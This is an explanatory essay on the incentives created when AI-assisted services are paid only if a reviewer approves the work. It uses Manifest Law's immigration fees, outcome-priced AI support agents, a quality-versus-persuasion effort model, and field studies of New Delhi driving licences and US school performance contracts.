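# Incentives when AI services are paid for passing a human evaluator

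## What pay-on-approval contracts are and who is party to them

Under a pay-on-approval contract, some or all of a supplier's fee depends on a third party approving the work. An immigration lawyer, for example, may collect the last part of a fee only if the government grants the client's petition. The client buys the work and wants it approved. The supplier, a firm or person, produces the work with or without AI. The reviewer, who belongs to neither side, approves or rejects it. AI systems now do part of the drafting in some of these services, which gives more weight to an old doubt about whether such contracts reward good work or skill at winning approval.

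A homeowner hires an electrician to rewire a house, with half the price due at the start and half when the city inspector passes the job. Quality is how well the work has the property the review exists to check, which here is that the wiring will not shock anyone or start a fire. Persuasion is anything that raises the chance of approval without raising quality. It can be harmless, like neat labels on the fuse box, or harmful, like steering the inspector toward the good rooms or closing up a wall over a bad joint. A false approval occurs when the inspector passes wiring that falls short of the code, and the false-approval rate is the share of substandard jobs that pass. If an inspector sees 100 jobs, 20 of them substandard, and passes 5 of those 20, the false-approval rate is 25%. The trigger is the event that makes the second half of the price due under the contract, such as the inspector's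 first signature or the final permit for the whole house.

### Why a client may prefer to pay on approval

Few homeowners can tell a sound joint from a bad one, and almost none will open a wall to look. The buyer is therefore paying for effort they cannot see, a problem economists call moral hazard. One remedy is to hold back part of the price until an inspector approves the work. Suppose $5,000 depends on the inspector's approval, and one more day of careful work raises the chance of passing by ten percentage points. That day is worth $500 to the electrician (0.10 × $5,000), so an electrician who values a day at $400 will work it. Under a flat fee the extra day earns nothing, so the electrician will work it only out of conscience, concern for reputation or fear of a lawsuit. Hourly billing pays for the day whether or not it achieves anything. Holding back payment, however, rewards the electrician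 for raising the chance of approval, which tracks quality only as far as the inspector can tell good wiring from bad.

The client also shifts some of the risk of rejection to the supplier, who will want to be paid for taking it. A supplier who would do a job for a flat $8,000 has to charge $8,000 divided by the chance of approval to earn the same amount on average from a fee paid only on approval. That is about $8,800 at a 91% chance, about $14,500 at 55% and $25,000 at 32%.

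Those percentages come from real visa categories. *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026) gives the approval rates of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for April to June 2026. They were 91.0% for the O-1, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability, 32.2% for the EB-1A, the green-card route for much the same people, and 55.3% for the EB-2 NIW, a green-card route for professionals whose work serves the national interest. The EB-1A rate had been 74.7% in the last three months of 2024. The ordinary reason for letting a firm carry the risk of denial is that it can usually average its losses over many cases, while a single applicant can't, but averaging doesn't protect the firm when the reviewer becomes stricter with everyone at once.

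Suppliers and clients can divide the risk in several ways.

| Fee type | Supplier receives after approval | Supplier receives after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Rate × hours worked | Rate × hours worked |
| Flat | Whole fee | Whole fee |
| Refundable | Whole fee | Fee minus the refund |
| Part-contingent | Advance part plus approval part | Advance part only |
| Fully contingent | Whole fee | Nothing |

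A refundable fee and a part-contingent fee can pay the supplier the same amount. If 60% of a $10,000 fee is refundable, the supplier keeps $4,000 after a rejection, just as if the client had paid $4,000 in advance and owed $6,000 on approval. The two differ in who holds the $6,000 until the evaluator decides and who may then have to hand it over. A lawyer's contingency fee is fully contingent, and is often a share of the money won.

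### Manifest Law's contract

*Pay on Approval*, from the US immigration firm Manifest Law, sets out a partly contingent contract for EB-1 and EB-2 NIW petitions. The client makes the first payment on signing the engagement letter and the second before the firm submits the petition to USCIS, and neither is refundable. The third payment is due only after USCIS approves the petition. If USCIS denies it, the firm never sends the last invoice, and the client doesn't have to file a claim or meet a deadline.

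The firm sets the amounts client by client and does not publish them, so readers cannot see what share of the fee depends on approval, which is the number that matters most for incentives. On a $10,000 fee, a ten-percentage-point gain in the chance of approval would be worth $100 to the firm if the final payment were 10% of the fee, and $500 if it were 50%. An older price list, Manifest Law's *Move to the US on an EB2 NIW Visa*, has plans from $7,995 to $13,975, but those were for an earlier offer with refunds and give only a sense of scale.

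The firm's fee covers assessing the client's eligibility, planning the evidence, assembling recommendation letters and exhibits, drafting and reviewing the petition, filing it and tracking it to a decision. Government filing fees, postage, translations and credential evaluations are extra, and the client pays these costs whatever USCIS decides.

The client also pays extra if USCIS sends a request for evidence or a notice of intent to deny before it decides. The firm charges a flat $2,500 for the response, however long or complex, even if a denial follows. This term is slightly awkward because the firm earns extra money from an event that a thorough first filing makes less likely. Manifest Law's *Immigration Firms With a Money-Back Guarantee* (2026) says that careful preparation can reduce the risk of such a request. The incentive to file less thoroughly is probably weak, because answering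 takes work, a flat fee gives no reason to pad the response, and a request puts the third payment in doubt. Still, the firm could remove the incentive by including this work in the original fee, as it does on the most generous of its O-1 plans.

The client has duties too:

- attend every government interview and appointment, and respond to requests;
- give the firm only truthful, accurate and complete information;
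- keep up with the first two payments and any expenses;
- keep Manifest Law as counsel for any government request;
- neither withdraw the petition nor abandon the case after filing;
- meet disclosure conditions on earlier visa denials, arrests and immigration violations.

Most of the other terms in the engagement letter protect the firm from losing its fee because of something the client did, so the firm's risk is closer to the risk of the reviewer's decision alone. A client may switch lawyers, but doing so ends the arrangement and makes the final payment due even without the reviewer's approval.

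The main trigger, USCIS approval of the petition, also comes before the green card that most clients want. After approval, the applicant must still go through a consulate abroad or apply inside the United States to adjust status, and the firm bills separately for either. A client can therefore owe the third payment without yet having a green card.

For O-1 and some other visas, the firm uses refunds instead. Under the terms of Manifest Law's *No Win, No Fee*, a client whose petition fails gets a free second filing, a refund of part of the legal fee, or both, depending on the plan, and must request the refund in writing within 30 days. Despite the title, the client pays first, and the refund is a percentage fixed in the engagement letter. Approval rates may explain why the firm uses two designs, though Manifest Law does not give this as its reason. Where USCIS approves nine petitions in ten,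 the firm will seldom have to pay a refund. Where it approves a third or a half, the firm keeps two payments whatever happens and risks only the last. Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell which contract is riskier for the firm.

In either form, the promise concerns the fee. Manifest Law points out that professional-conduct rules bar lawyers from misleading clients about likely results and from implying that they can improperly influence an agency, so a firm can promise a refund but not a visa. Manifest Law also describes such guarantees as a sign of which cases a firm accepts.

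The firm's own accounts don't make clear how much of the petition AI prepares. Manifest OS, the sister company that supplies its software, gave the fullest description in an April 2026 funding announcement. It said the lawyers use AI agents for work ranging from document gathering and questionnaires to form filling and drafting, and that attorneys review every AI-generated document in several rounds before signing off. Manifest Law's client guide, *Building a Strong Case Together*, describes the attorney writing the petition over one to three months. It mentions AI as a research aid and as something clients should use with care, but not as a drafter. Manifest Law's *AI-powered. Boutique quality. Enterprise scale*, written for prospective employees, describes technology that "removes the busywork rather than replacing the lawyer." These accounts would fit a process in which AI writes the first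 draft of the whole argument and a lawyer reworks it, or one in which AI drafts forms and routine letters and a lawyer writes the rest.

The software may come to shape case strategy as well as drafting. After the funding round, Manifest Law announced that Manifest OS is building a tool that will show attorneys live USCIS data on evidence requests, denials and approvals, so that they can base strategy on what is working now. The firm also ties its attorneys' compensation partly to client outcomes, so the person signing the petition shares the firm's incentive.

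### Outcome-based pricing by AI vendors

Software companies have been moving toward outcome-based pricing, which means charging for each successful result instead of for time, usage or access. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* distinguishes four forms: a price per success, a fee that varies with the success rate over a period, a fixed fee with refunds or bonuses around agreed thresholds, and prepaid credits that only a success uses up.

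In 2026 OpenAI also began giving some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support interaction, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. OpenAI has not announced the offer, and its terms, prices and customers are unknown. TNW, in *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, said it had not independently verified the report. Outcome-based pricing appeals to buyers because the vendor bears the cost of failed attempts, which customers pay for when they are charged by the token (the unit of text that AI companies meter). But a vendor unsure of its success rate has to charge more per success, as TNW notes.

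These fees are most established in customer support. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 when its AI agent Fin resolves a conversation. Under the definition in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation is resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the person either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk, the conversation counts as resolved after 24 hours without a reply from the person. Someone who gives up in frustration therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom removes the charge if the person later returns to the same conversation.

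The payment trigger is stranger in Intercom's sales version, because the vendor's own software determines which fee is due. Fin checks whether a prospective buyer qualifies. The business owes $9.99 if Fin classifies the person as qualified and routes them accordingly, and $0.99 if Fin classifies them as unqualified, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from one result as from the other. The business writes the criteria for qualifying and can review the conversations behind its bill.

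Zendesk, a competitor, bills only for resolutions that are "verified". Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a "contained" resolution as a request that the AI agent handled without human involvement or follow-up, and a "verified" one as having additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk says verification consists of rule-based checks and an AI assessment of the whole conversation, with a 72-hour window in which the customer can return. This is stricter than counting a customer's silence as a resolution, but Zendesk runs both the agent and the check. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* illustrates the worry with an invented furniture shopper who gives up on a chatbot and buys from a rival. The conversation goes quiet, passes the AI check and costs the retailer $2. The example shows that this mistake is possible,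 but not how often it happens.

A visa officer is a different sort of judge. The officer works for neither party and gains nothing from Manifest Law's third payment, whereas in customer support the vendor's own software often decides what counts as success, sometimes by criteria that the buyer has set. On that count pay-on-approval looks like the cleaner arrangement. But the independence comes with a change in what the client wants. A business that pays $0.99 for a false success has lost money and has a reason to go looking for more of them. An applicant whose weak petition succeeds has the visa, and no complaint. Client and supplier both want the same yes, and neither has much reason to ask how the supplier got it. (The homeowner does have a reason, since the fire would be at home.)

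Some contracts fall in between. Boundless, an immigration service, pays its approval-based refund only for denials that it attributes to an error by itself or its partner attorneys, according to Manifest Law's July 2026 comparison of five providers. The refund therefore depends on both the government's decision and Boundless's own judgment of who was at fault.

It is hard to say how common true third-party triggers are. The nearest figure comes from an email survey of software executives by Kyle Poyar, a former operating partner at the venture capital firm OpenView. The Information reported that 5% of 230 enterprise software firms charge for AI mainly by outcome today and that 31% expect to by mid-2029. These figures cover completed tasks of every kind and do not separate out contracts in which an outside reviewer decides. Manifest Law's comparison of five immigration providers cannot be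 used to estimate a rate either, because it lists only firms that publish some form of refund after a denial.

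## How payment for approval divides effort between quality and persuasion

A fee that depends on approval encourages the supplier to work harder and also affects what it works on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When a job has several parts, paying for one draws attention away from the others. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher may work harder, but may also stop teaching creative thinking and writing to drill students on whatever the test covers.

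That is still teaching, of a narrow kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a 1989 case in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating. A fee for approval can encourage people to move effort from one kind of quality to another, as the first teacher does, or to stop producing quality and work on persuasion instead, as the second did.

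Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask why home-remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. Commercial construction contracts often include one. Their answer is that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, and homeowners mostly can't. In their model, a contractor works a certain number of hours for a flat fee and will divide them between speed and care however the homeowner wants. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to spend all those hours on speed, and a job done with no care is worth nothing, so the best bonus is zero. This result is extreme because the model treats hours as perfectly interchangeable. More generally, the harder one part of a job is to measure, the less a buyer should pay for results on another part that uses the same time.

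*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than what the payer wants. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best choice of effort, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk. How far they fall short depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the payer's objective.

In both of these theories, the person paying suffers from the distortion and so has a reason to weaken the incentive. Under an approval contract, a client who wants the approval itself, such as a visa applicant, has no such reason and so is unlikely to make that correction.

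### A small model

Suppose the chance of approval, p, is

p = a + bq + ks

where q is effort spent on quality and s is effort spent on persuasion. The chance of approval with neither is a, while b and k are the amounts that one unit of each effort adds. The supplier receives a fee F on approval. Quality effort costs c_q q²/2 and persuasion effort costs c_s s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The supplier's expected profit is

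F(a + bq + ks) − c_q q²/2 − c_s s²/2

At the margin, another unit of quality effort brings in Fb and costs c_q q. The supplier keeps adding effort until the two are equal, and does the same for persuasion, which gives

q = Fb/c_q and s = Fk/c_s

F is only the part of the fee that depends on approval, so Manifest Law's two advance payments would drop out of the calculation.

In this example, F = $5,000, a = 0.2, b = 0.04, k = 0.02 and both cost parameters are 50. A unit of quality effort adds four percentage points to the chance of approval, which raises the expected payment by $200. The marginal cost of quality effort rises by $50 with each unit, so the supplier stops at 4 units. A unit of persuasion raises the expected payment by $100, and its marginal cost rises at the same rate, so the supplier stops at 2 units. The chance of approval is then 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.04, or 40%.

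| Case | Quality effort | Persuasion effort | Chance of approval | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 2 | 40% | $1,500 |
| Fee doubles to $10,000 | 8 | 4 | 60% | $4,000 |
| Persuasion cost falls from 50 to 5 | 4 | 20 | 76% | $2,400 |
| Both costs fall from 50 to 25 | 8 | 4 | 60% | $2,000 |

Doubling the fee doubles both efforts and leaves their ratio alone. Dividing one formula by the other shows why:

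q/s = (b/k) × (c_s/c_q)

A higher fee for approval raises the return on quality and on persuasion in the same proportion, so a client cannot get a better mix of the two by offering more money. The mix depends on how much each kind of effort influences the reviewer and on what each costs.

A larger fee may still do good on balance because it also buys more quality. Leaving aside the supplier's costs, a larger fee in the starting case helps the public as long as a unit of persuasion does less than twice as much harm as a unit of quality does good. When the cost of persuasion falls to 5, the harm must be less than one-fifth of the good. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point in a footnote, that if workers can waste resources manipulating the measure, the best incentive balances that waste against the real work it brings.

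No fee will get a supplier to choose some mixes of quality and persuasion. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents Hermalin and Katz's (1991) result that no contract can get someone to take an action if a cheaper mix of other actions gives the same chances of each outcome. Suppose a client wants 8 units of quality and no persuasion, which would give a 52% chance of approval and cost the supplier $1,600. The supplier could get the same 52% chance for $1,280 with 6.4 units of quality and 3.2 of persuasion. While payment depends on approval alone, the supplier will never choose the mix without persuasion, because the client can't tell from an approval which mix produced it.

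### What cheaper AI work changes

The last two rows of the table show two possible effects of AI. If AI makes only persuasion cheaper, the chance of approval rises from 40% to 76% and quality doesn't change. If it halves the cost of both persuasion and quality, quality doubles but the chance of approval rises only to 60%. Anyone judging the supplier by its approval rate would therefore see a larger improvement in the first case, even though the work got no better.

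These numbers are invented, and the tenfold fall in one row is much larger than the halving in the other, so the table can't show which kind of AI is more profitable in general. It does show that a supplier can gain a lot ($900 a case here) from a tool that does nothing for quality. Finding out how much real AI systems lower the cost of persuasion would require measurement. The model also treats the set of submitted cases as fixed, although cheaper work affects which cases suppliers submit.

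So far, cheaper persuasion has not reduced quality, partly because the formula for approval is a straight line. But the chance of approval can't exceed 100%. If the persuasion cost falls below about 3.1, the supplier reaches that limit and starts choosing the cheapest mix of quality and persuasion that stays there. At a persuasion cost of 1, that mix is about 1.5 units of quality and 37 of persuasion, which makes approval certain but cuts quality by more than half. Real approval chances probably level off before 100%, in which case quality would start to fall at a higher persuasion cost.

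### When both efforts use the same hours

The model also assumes that persuasion takes nothing away from quality work. In a small firm, the same lawyer may gather the evidence and polish the argument, and an evening spent on one is an evening lost to the other. To include this, add a term dqs to the supplier's costs. Each unit of persuasion then makes every unit of quality d dollars more expensive, and the supplier chooses

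q = F(bc_s − kd)/(c_q c_s − d²)

and s = F(kc_q − bd)/(c_q c_s − d²), as long as neither comes out negative and d² is less than c_q c_s.

With d = 5 and the other starting numbers, the supplier does 3.8 units of quality and 1.6 of persuasion, and has a 39% chance of approval. If AI cuts the persuasion cost from 50 to 5, persuasion rises to 17.8 units, quality falls to 2.2, and the chance of approval rises to 64%. With d = 10, the same cut reduces quality to zero, yet the chance of approval still rises from 37.5% to 60%. In general, a lower persuasion cost reduces quality whenever the two efforts compete and the supplier is doing some of each.

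A larger fee can also lower quality. Many suppliers would do some careful work for a flat fee, if only out of professional pride. Once such a supplier is doing both careful work and persuasion, raising the approval-dependent fee reduces quality if d is greater than bc_s/k. That threshold is $100 when the persuasion cost is 50, which is outside the range where the formula works, but only $10 when the persuasion cost is 5. A low persuasion cost can therefore cause a fee that used to raise quality to reduce it, much as the speed bonus does in the home-remodeling example.

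AI may also have the opposite effect, by weakening the competition between quality and persuasion for the lawyer's hours. If software does all the polishing without the lawyer's involvement, d falls to zero and quality returns to 4. The effect depends on whose time the AI-written persuasion still takes. Attorney review of AI drafts, as at Manifest Law, is a sensible safeguard, but a longer and more elaborate petition still takes up lawyers' hours, some of which might have gone into finding better evidence.

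### Presentation that informs and presentation that misleads

The single term ks treats all persuasion alike, although much of it helps the reviewer judge the work. A reviewer with a thousand-page file can miss strong evidence on page 700, and an index that points to it helps both the applicant and the reviewer by making real merit easier to see. A recommendation letter that inflates the applicant's part in a famous project instead substitutes exaggeration for merit. Neither the index nor the letter changes the quality of the underlying work.

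Informative and misleading presentation differ in which files they help. Clear organization helps a strong file most and may even hurt a thin one by making its gaps obvious, while inflated claims can help a thin file just as much as a strong one. In the model, informative presentation raises b, the amount that each unit of quality adds to the chance of approval, while misleading presentation raises the chance of approval whatever the quality. If clearer files raised b from 0.04 to 0.06 in the starting case, the supplier would put in 6 units of quality instead of 4, because the reviewer would notice more of it. An AI system that was good at making evidence easy to check could therefore give the supplier a reason to do better work, even if the system did none of that work itself.

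The same feature can serve either quality or persuasion. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites earlier research on company reports, which finds that managers sometimes add complexity to give investors more precise detail and sometimes to make the report harder to understand. Length and technical density are therefore poor evidence of a supplier's intent.

Presentation can mislead a reviewer who isn't gullible, even without lies. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, and must then report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

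Out of every 100 defendants, the judge convicts none if there is no investigation and 30 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of those 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all. The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, which is no better than acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

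If the defendants were submissions and the guilty ones were those that met the standard, half of the approvals would be false, and the false-approval rate (the share of substandard submissions approved) would be 43%. The method works because the decision is yes or no. The supplier gains nothing from evidence beyond what approval requires, and loses nothing if a submission that would fail anyway looks worse. The supplier therefore does best when sound and unsound work look alike and just meet the reviewer's threshold. A stricter reviewer would approve less unsound work. If the judge convicted only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions, about 3 of them of innocent people.

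Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion in this literature as influencing behavior by providing information, so the reviewer in these models always understands where the information came from. The prosecutor also cannot hide a bad result, whereas someone preparing a petition can usually leave out a weak letter or an awkward fact. In theory, leaving things out shouldn't help when the reviewer can verify whatever the supplier does disclose, because a sensible reviewer would assume that anything missing was unfavorable, and suppliers would end up disclosing everything. But *Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes earlier laboratory experiments in which senders often withheld unfavorable information and receivers stayed too optimistic about what they hadn't seen. An officer who has read thousands of petitions may well be warier than a laboratory subject, but is probably less wary than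 the judge in the model.

### When suppliers differ in skill at persuasion

Persuasion can also make approval less informative. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push that action higher. As the stakes rise, or as the signal becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A contract that pays on approval raises the stakes for the supplier. In the small model, a firm with a persuasion cost of 50 has a 40% chance of approval, while a firm with a persuasion cost of 5 has a 76% chance, even though their work is of the same quality. An applicant comparing the two would learn which firm is better at persuading, and might reasonably hire it for that.

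Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) works out how much weight a decision-maker should put on a score that people can game. The score equals a person's true merit plus some gaming, and people game it more when it gets more weight. In the paper's numerical example, merit and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If a naive decision-maker gives the score a weight of 1, as if nobody gamed it, merit accounts for only half the variation in scores, and the decisions are no more accurate than if the decision-maker had ignored the score.

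A reviewer who keeps adjusting to the latest data settles at a weight of about 0.68. The best weight is lower, about 0.59, because relying less on the score discourages gaming and so makes the score more accurate. Once people have responded to the lower weight, the score is accurate enough to justify a weight of about 0.74, but a reviewer who raises the weight to that level brings the gaming back.

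In this model, scores become a worse signal of quality because suppliers differ in their ability to game them. If every supplier inflated its scores by the same amount, the reviewer could subtract that amount and lose no information. This suggests that a persuasion tool available to every supplier might harm the signal less than one that only a few have, though the reviewer would still have to notice that scores had risen and raise the standard.

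The theory doesn't always hold outside the model. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students bought more test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did in college. Frankel and Kartik allow for something like this, since a decision-maker may want to reward the ability to raise a score if that ability is itself useful later. Studying for a test can teach something, but it is hard to see what lasting benefit comes from describing the same evidence more flatteringly in a petition or a product application.

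### When the review is accurate

There is still a strong case for paying on approval when the reviewer is hard to fool. If persuasion has no effect on the chance of approval, k is zero and the supplier puts all its effort into quality, so a larger fee leads to better work without more persuasion. The client gets this benefit without having to understand the work, which was the original reason for paying on approval.

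Paying for approval may be better than paying a flat fee, even when the reviewer is imperfect. Under a flat fee, the supplier in the small model does no quality work. Real suppliers would do some, but a contract that produces 4 units of quality and 20 of persuasion may still be better than one that produces 2 units of quality and no persuasion. That depends on how much harm the persuasion does, and to whom.

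Other ways of paying for AI also have faults. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that charging by the token encourages wordy answers, and that subscriptions encourage providers to save money by doing worse work. They favor paying for performance, but acknowledge that evaluating AI work is noisy and costly. They describe an experiment in which the user wants a provider to use the best of three older OpenAI models but can't see which one did the work. The contract pays $0.03 for any answer of at least 250 tokens, without further inspection. A stronger model inspects shorter answers, and the provider earns $0.47 for each one it judges favorably. The user was 14% better off than under the best simpler contract, which paid on length alone.

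The provider in that experiment could choose only which model to use. A provider that could also pad its answers could easily collect the three cents and avoid the inspection. Paying for length worked because nobody was trying to make answers longer, but a provider paid this way would soon have a reason to do so.

A reviewer must be able to see the quality that matters, as well as be hard to fool. If an electrical inspector tests every outlet but never looks inside the walls, a fee that depends on the inspector's signature encourages good work on the outlets but gives the electrician little incentive to take care with the hidden wiring, even if the inspector is impossible to charm.

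## Paying for a pass: driving licenses and school tests

To tell better work from better persuasion, someone has to measure the quality again with a check that doesn't affect anyone's pay. Researchers have done this for driving licenses in India and for reading and mathematics lessons in American schools.

### The New Delhi license experiment

Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, 2006) followed 822 people who wanted a first car license in New Delhi. Applicants start with a temporary license, which lets them practice with a licensed companion. After 30 days they can take a road test for the permanent one. Most people who get a license hire an agent, an unofficial go-between who deals with the licensing office for a fee.

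The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. One group could earn a bonus of 2,000 rupees, a little over a third of the average monthly salary among those with jobs, for getting the permanent license within 31 days of the temporary one. Another received up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons. The comparison group got neither. Everyone could collect 800 rupees for returning at the end to answer questions.

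Those who got a license then took a surprise driving test. A driving school gave the test, and its examiners did not know which group anyone belonged to. They began with a few questions about the car, such as which pedal was the brake and where the clutch was. Anyone who couldn't answer failed immediately, because the examiner would not take them out on the road. The failure rates in the table count only these people, so passing by this measure required very little knowledge of driving.

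| | Comparison | Bonus | Free lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a permanent license | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| Average days from temporary to permanent license | 48 | about 30 | about 53 |
| License holders who hired an agent | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| License holders who failed the surprise test | 61% | 69% | 11% |

People offered the bonus got licenses more often and much faster, but the bonus did not get them to learn to drive. Among license holders, 77% of the bonus group said nobody had taught them to drive, compared with 49% of the comparison group. The eight-point difference in failure rates between the two groups of license holders is not statistically significant, so the bonus may not have made the average license holder a worse driver.

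The bonus created many more license holders of the same poor standard. Out of every 100 people in the comparison group, about 39 got a license, and about 24 of those failed the surprise test. In the bonus group, about 65 got a license and 45 of them failed. The bonus therefore added 26 licenses per 100 people, and about 21 of those went to people who could not drive. The failure figures assume that the few license holders who skipped the final session drove about as well as the rest. The published version of the study, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), also concludes that the bonus group was more likely to get licenses without knowing how to drive.

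Free lessons, by contrast, cut the failure rate to 11% but did little to improve people's chances of getting a license. Among those who tried to get one, the lesson group succeeded only about five percentage points more often than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers lost touch with more people in the comparison and lesson groups (13% and 15%) than in the bonus group (4%), and some of the missing people may have had licenses. To check whether this could explain the difference, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that the missing people in those two groups got licenses as often as the bonus group did. That would raise the rates to 45% and 54%, still well below the bonus group's 65%.

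Skill mattered so little because the official road test barely measured it. Some license holders had first taken the test without an agent. Among them, 74% of those who later failed the surprise test had passed the official one at the first attempt, compared with 65% of those who later passed the surprise test. The official test therefore had a false-approval rate of around 74% in this group, and bad drivers were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass it than good ones. These figures leave out people who never got a license, so they are not the test's overall pass rates. Still, in the effort model's terms, quality added almost nothing to the chance of approval.

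Bertrand and colleagues think the examiners failed people arbitrarily to push them toward agents. Laziness would be a more innocent explanation, but it seems less likely because an examiner already sitting in the car needs very little extra effort to notice that the driver can't drive.

### What the agents sold

Agents mainly got their clients out of the official road test. In the comparison group, 94% of license holders who didn't use an agent had taken it at least once, compared with 12% of those who did. Agents' clients were also 38 percentage points more likely to fail the surprise test.

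The official fees came to 450 rupees, but the average license holder in the comparison group spent 1,127, and nearly all of the difference went to agents. An agent cost about 600 rupees and saved two hours at the licensing office. The researchers estimated that learning to drive took about 1,000 rupees in fees and 20 hours of a person's time, worth another 800 rupees. Learning to drive was therefore about three times as expensive as hiring an agent, and it was a less certain way to get the license.

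The project later sent six actors to 224 agents to find out what the agents would and wouldn't do. Each actor told one of six stories. Some said they had all the right papers and could drive, while others said they had some problem.

| Actor's story | Agents who could get the license | Average final price (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | All | 1,278 |
| Can't drive and has no time to learn | All | 1,341 |
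| No proof of age | 81% | 1,607 |
| No proof of residence | 50% | 2,563 |
| Needs the license in under 30 days | 8% | 1,975 |
| Can't come back to the licensing office | 5% | 1,595 |

Agents charged twice as much when an applicant had no proof of residence, but only about 60 rupees more when the applicant couldn't drive, which is within the ordinary variation between agents. Bertrand and colleagues favor the explanation that an official's superiors can check later whether a document is in the file or whether 30 days have passed, but not how well somebody drove on the day of the test, at least until there is an accident. So corruption undermined the requirement that drivers be able to drive, which the procedure existed to enforce, and left much of the paperwork intact.

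Three features of the New Delhi case may limit how far it applies to contracts that pay on approval. First, the route to approval was bribery, and in 81% of the conversations the agents told the actors that they would handle any bribes themselves. A reviewer who takes no money has to be persuaded by the work or its presentation, which is harder and leaves more room for quality to count. Second, the bonus went to the applicant, while the agents, who most resembled suppliers, got nothing extra. Third, the bonus rewarded speed as well as approval, which favors the quickest route, although 20 hours of lessons would have fit into a month.

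The experiment establishes only that when the reviewer ignores quality, a larger reward for approval leads to more approvals without improving quality. This held even though the applicants had their own reason to learn, since they would be the ones driving.

### Texarkana

Performance contracts in American schools are closer to the contracts in question, since the supplier is a company and there are no bribes. A school district hires a firm to teach some of its students and pays according to how much their measured achievement improves. By the time of Hall and Stucker's *Performance Contracting in Education* (1971), nearly 100 districts had tried this in reading or mathematics.

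The best-known early contract was in Texarkana, Arkansas, in the 1969–70 school year. Dorsett Educational Systems ran a mostly federally funded program there to reduce dropouts, and was to be paid for raising students' achievement by more than one grade level. The early results looked very good, but became doubtful when it emerged that the firm had been "teaching to the tests", in the words of *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, a 1973 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

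Teaching to the test means preparing students for a particular test at the expense of the subject it is supposed to measure. A reading test can cover only a small sample of the words and passages a student might meet. A student who gets 80% of a fair sample right can probably handle about 80% of the rest, but that inference fails if the student has practiced the sample.

Critics use the phrase "teaching to the test" for different things. *Teaching to the test*, an essay that calls the whole issue "a very large red herring", points out that teachers can coach students on the exact questions only if test security is lax. If the test is secure, they can only drill students in the format, with multiple-choice exercises and practice papers. That wastes some time but is much less serious than handing out the answers. The accusation in Texarkana was the more serious one, that questions from the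 test had got into the lessons.

### The federal experiment

By then, Texarkana's early results had encouraged the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal antipoverty agency, to set up a much larger trial. It cost about $6 million and ran in 18 school districts in 1970–71. Six firms each taught remedial reading and mathematics in three districts, to children in grades 1–3 and 7–9 who were well behind. About 27,000 students took part, including control groups at other schools in the same districts.

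A firm could earn up to 75% of the contract price from students' gains between standardized tests at the start and end of the year. One firm guaranteed that its older students would gain 1.5 grade levels. It would receive $82.50 for each student who reached that mark in a subject, and $15 for every further tenth of a grade. If a student gained 1.5 grades in reading and 1.4 in mathematics, the firm would earn $82.50 for the reading and nothing for the mathematics. Terms like these give a firm good reason to focus on students close to the threshold and little reason to help those far below it.

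OEO took several precautions against another Texarkana. The firms' students took one set of tests to determine payment and a separate set to evaluate the program. Most grades had three payment tests, and each student took one at random. One contractor removed the publishers' names from the test booklets, and another checked the firms' teaching materials for anything too close to the test questions.

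The firms' students did about as well as the control groups on the evaluation tests. OEO could express ten of the comparisons in grade levels, one for each subject in each grade from the second up. Five were ties, two favored the firms by a tenth of a grade, and three favored the ordinary schools by one or two tenths. OEO concluded that the firms had done no better than traditional teaching.

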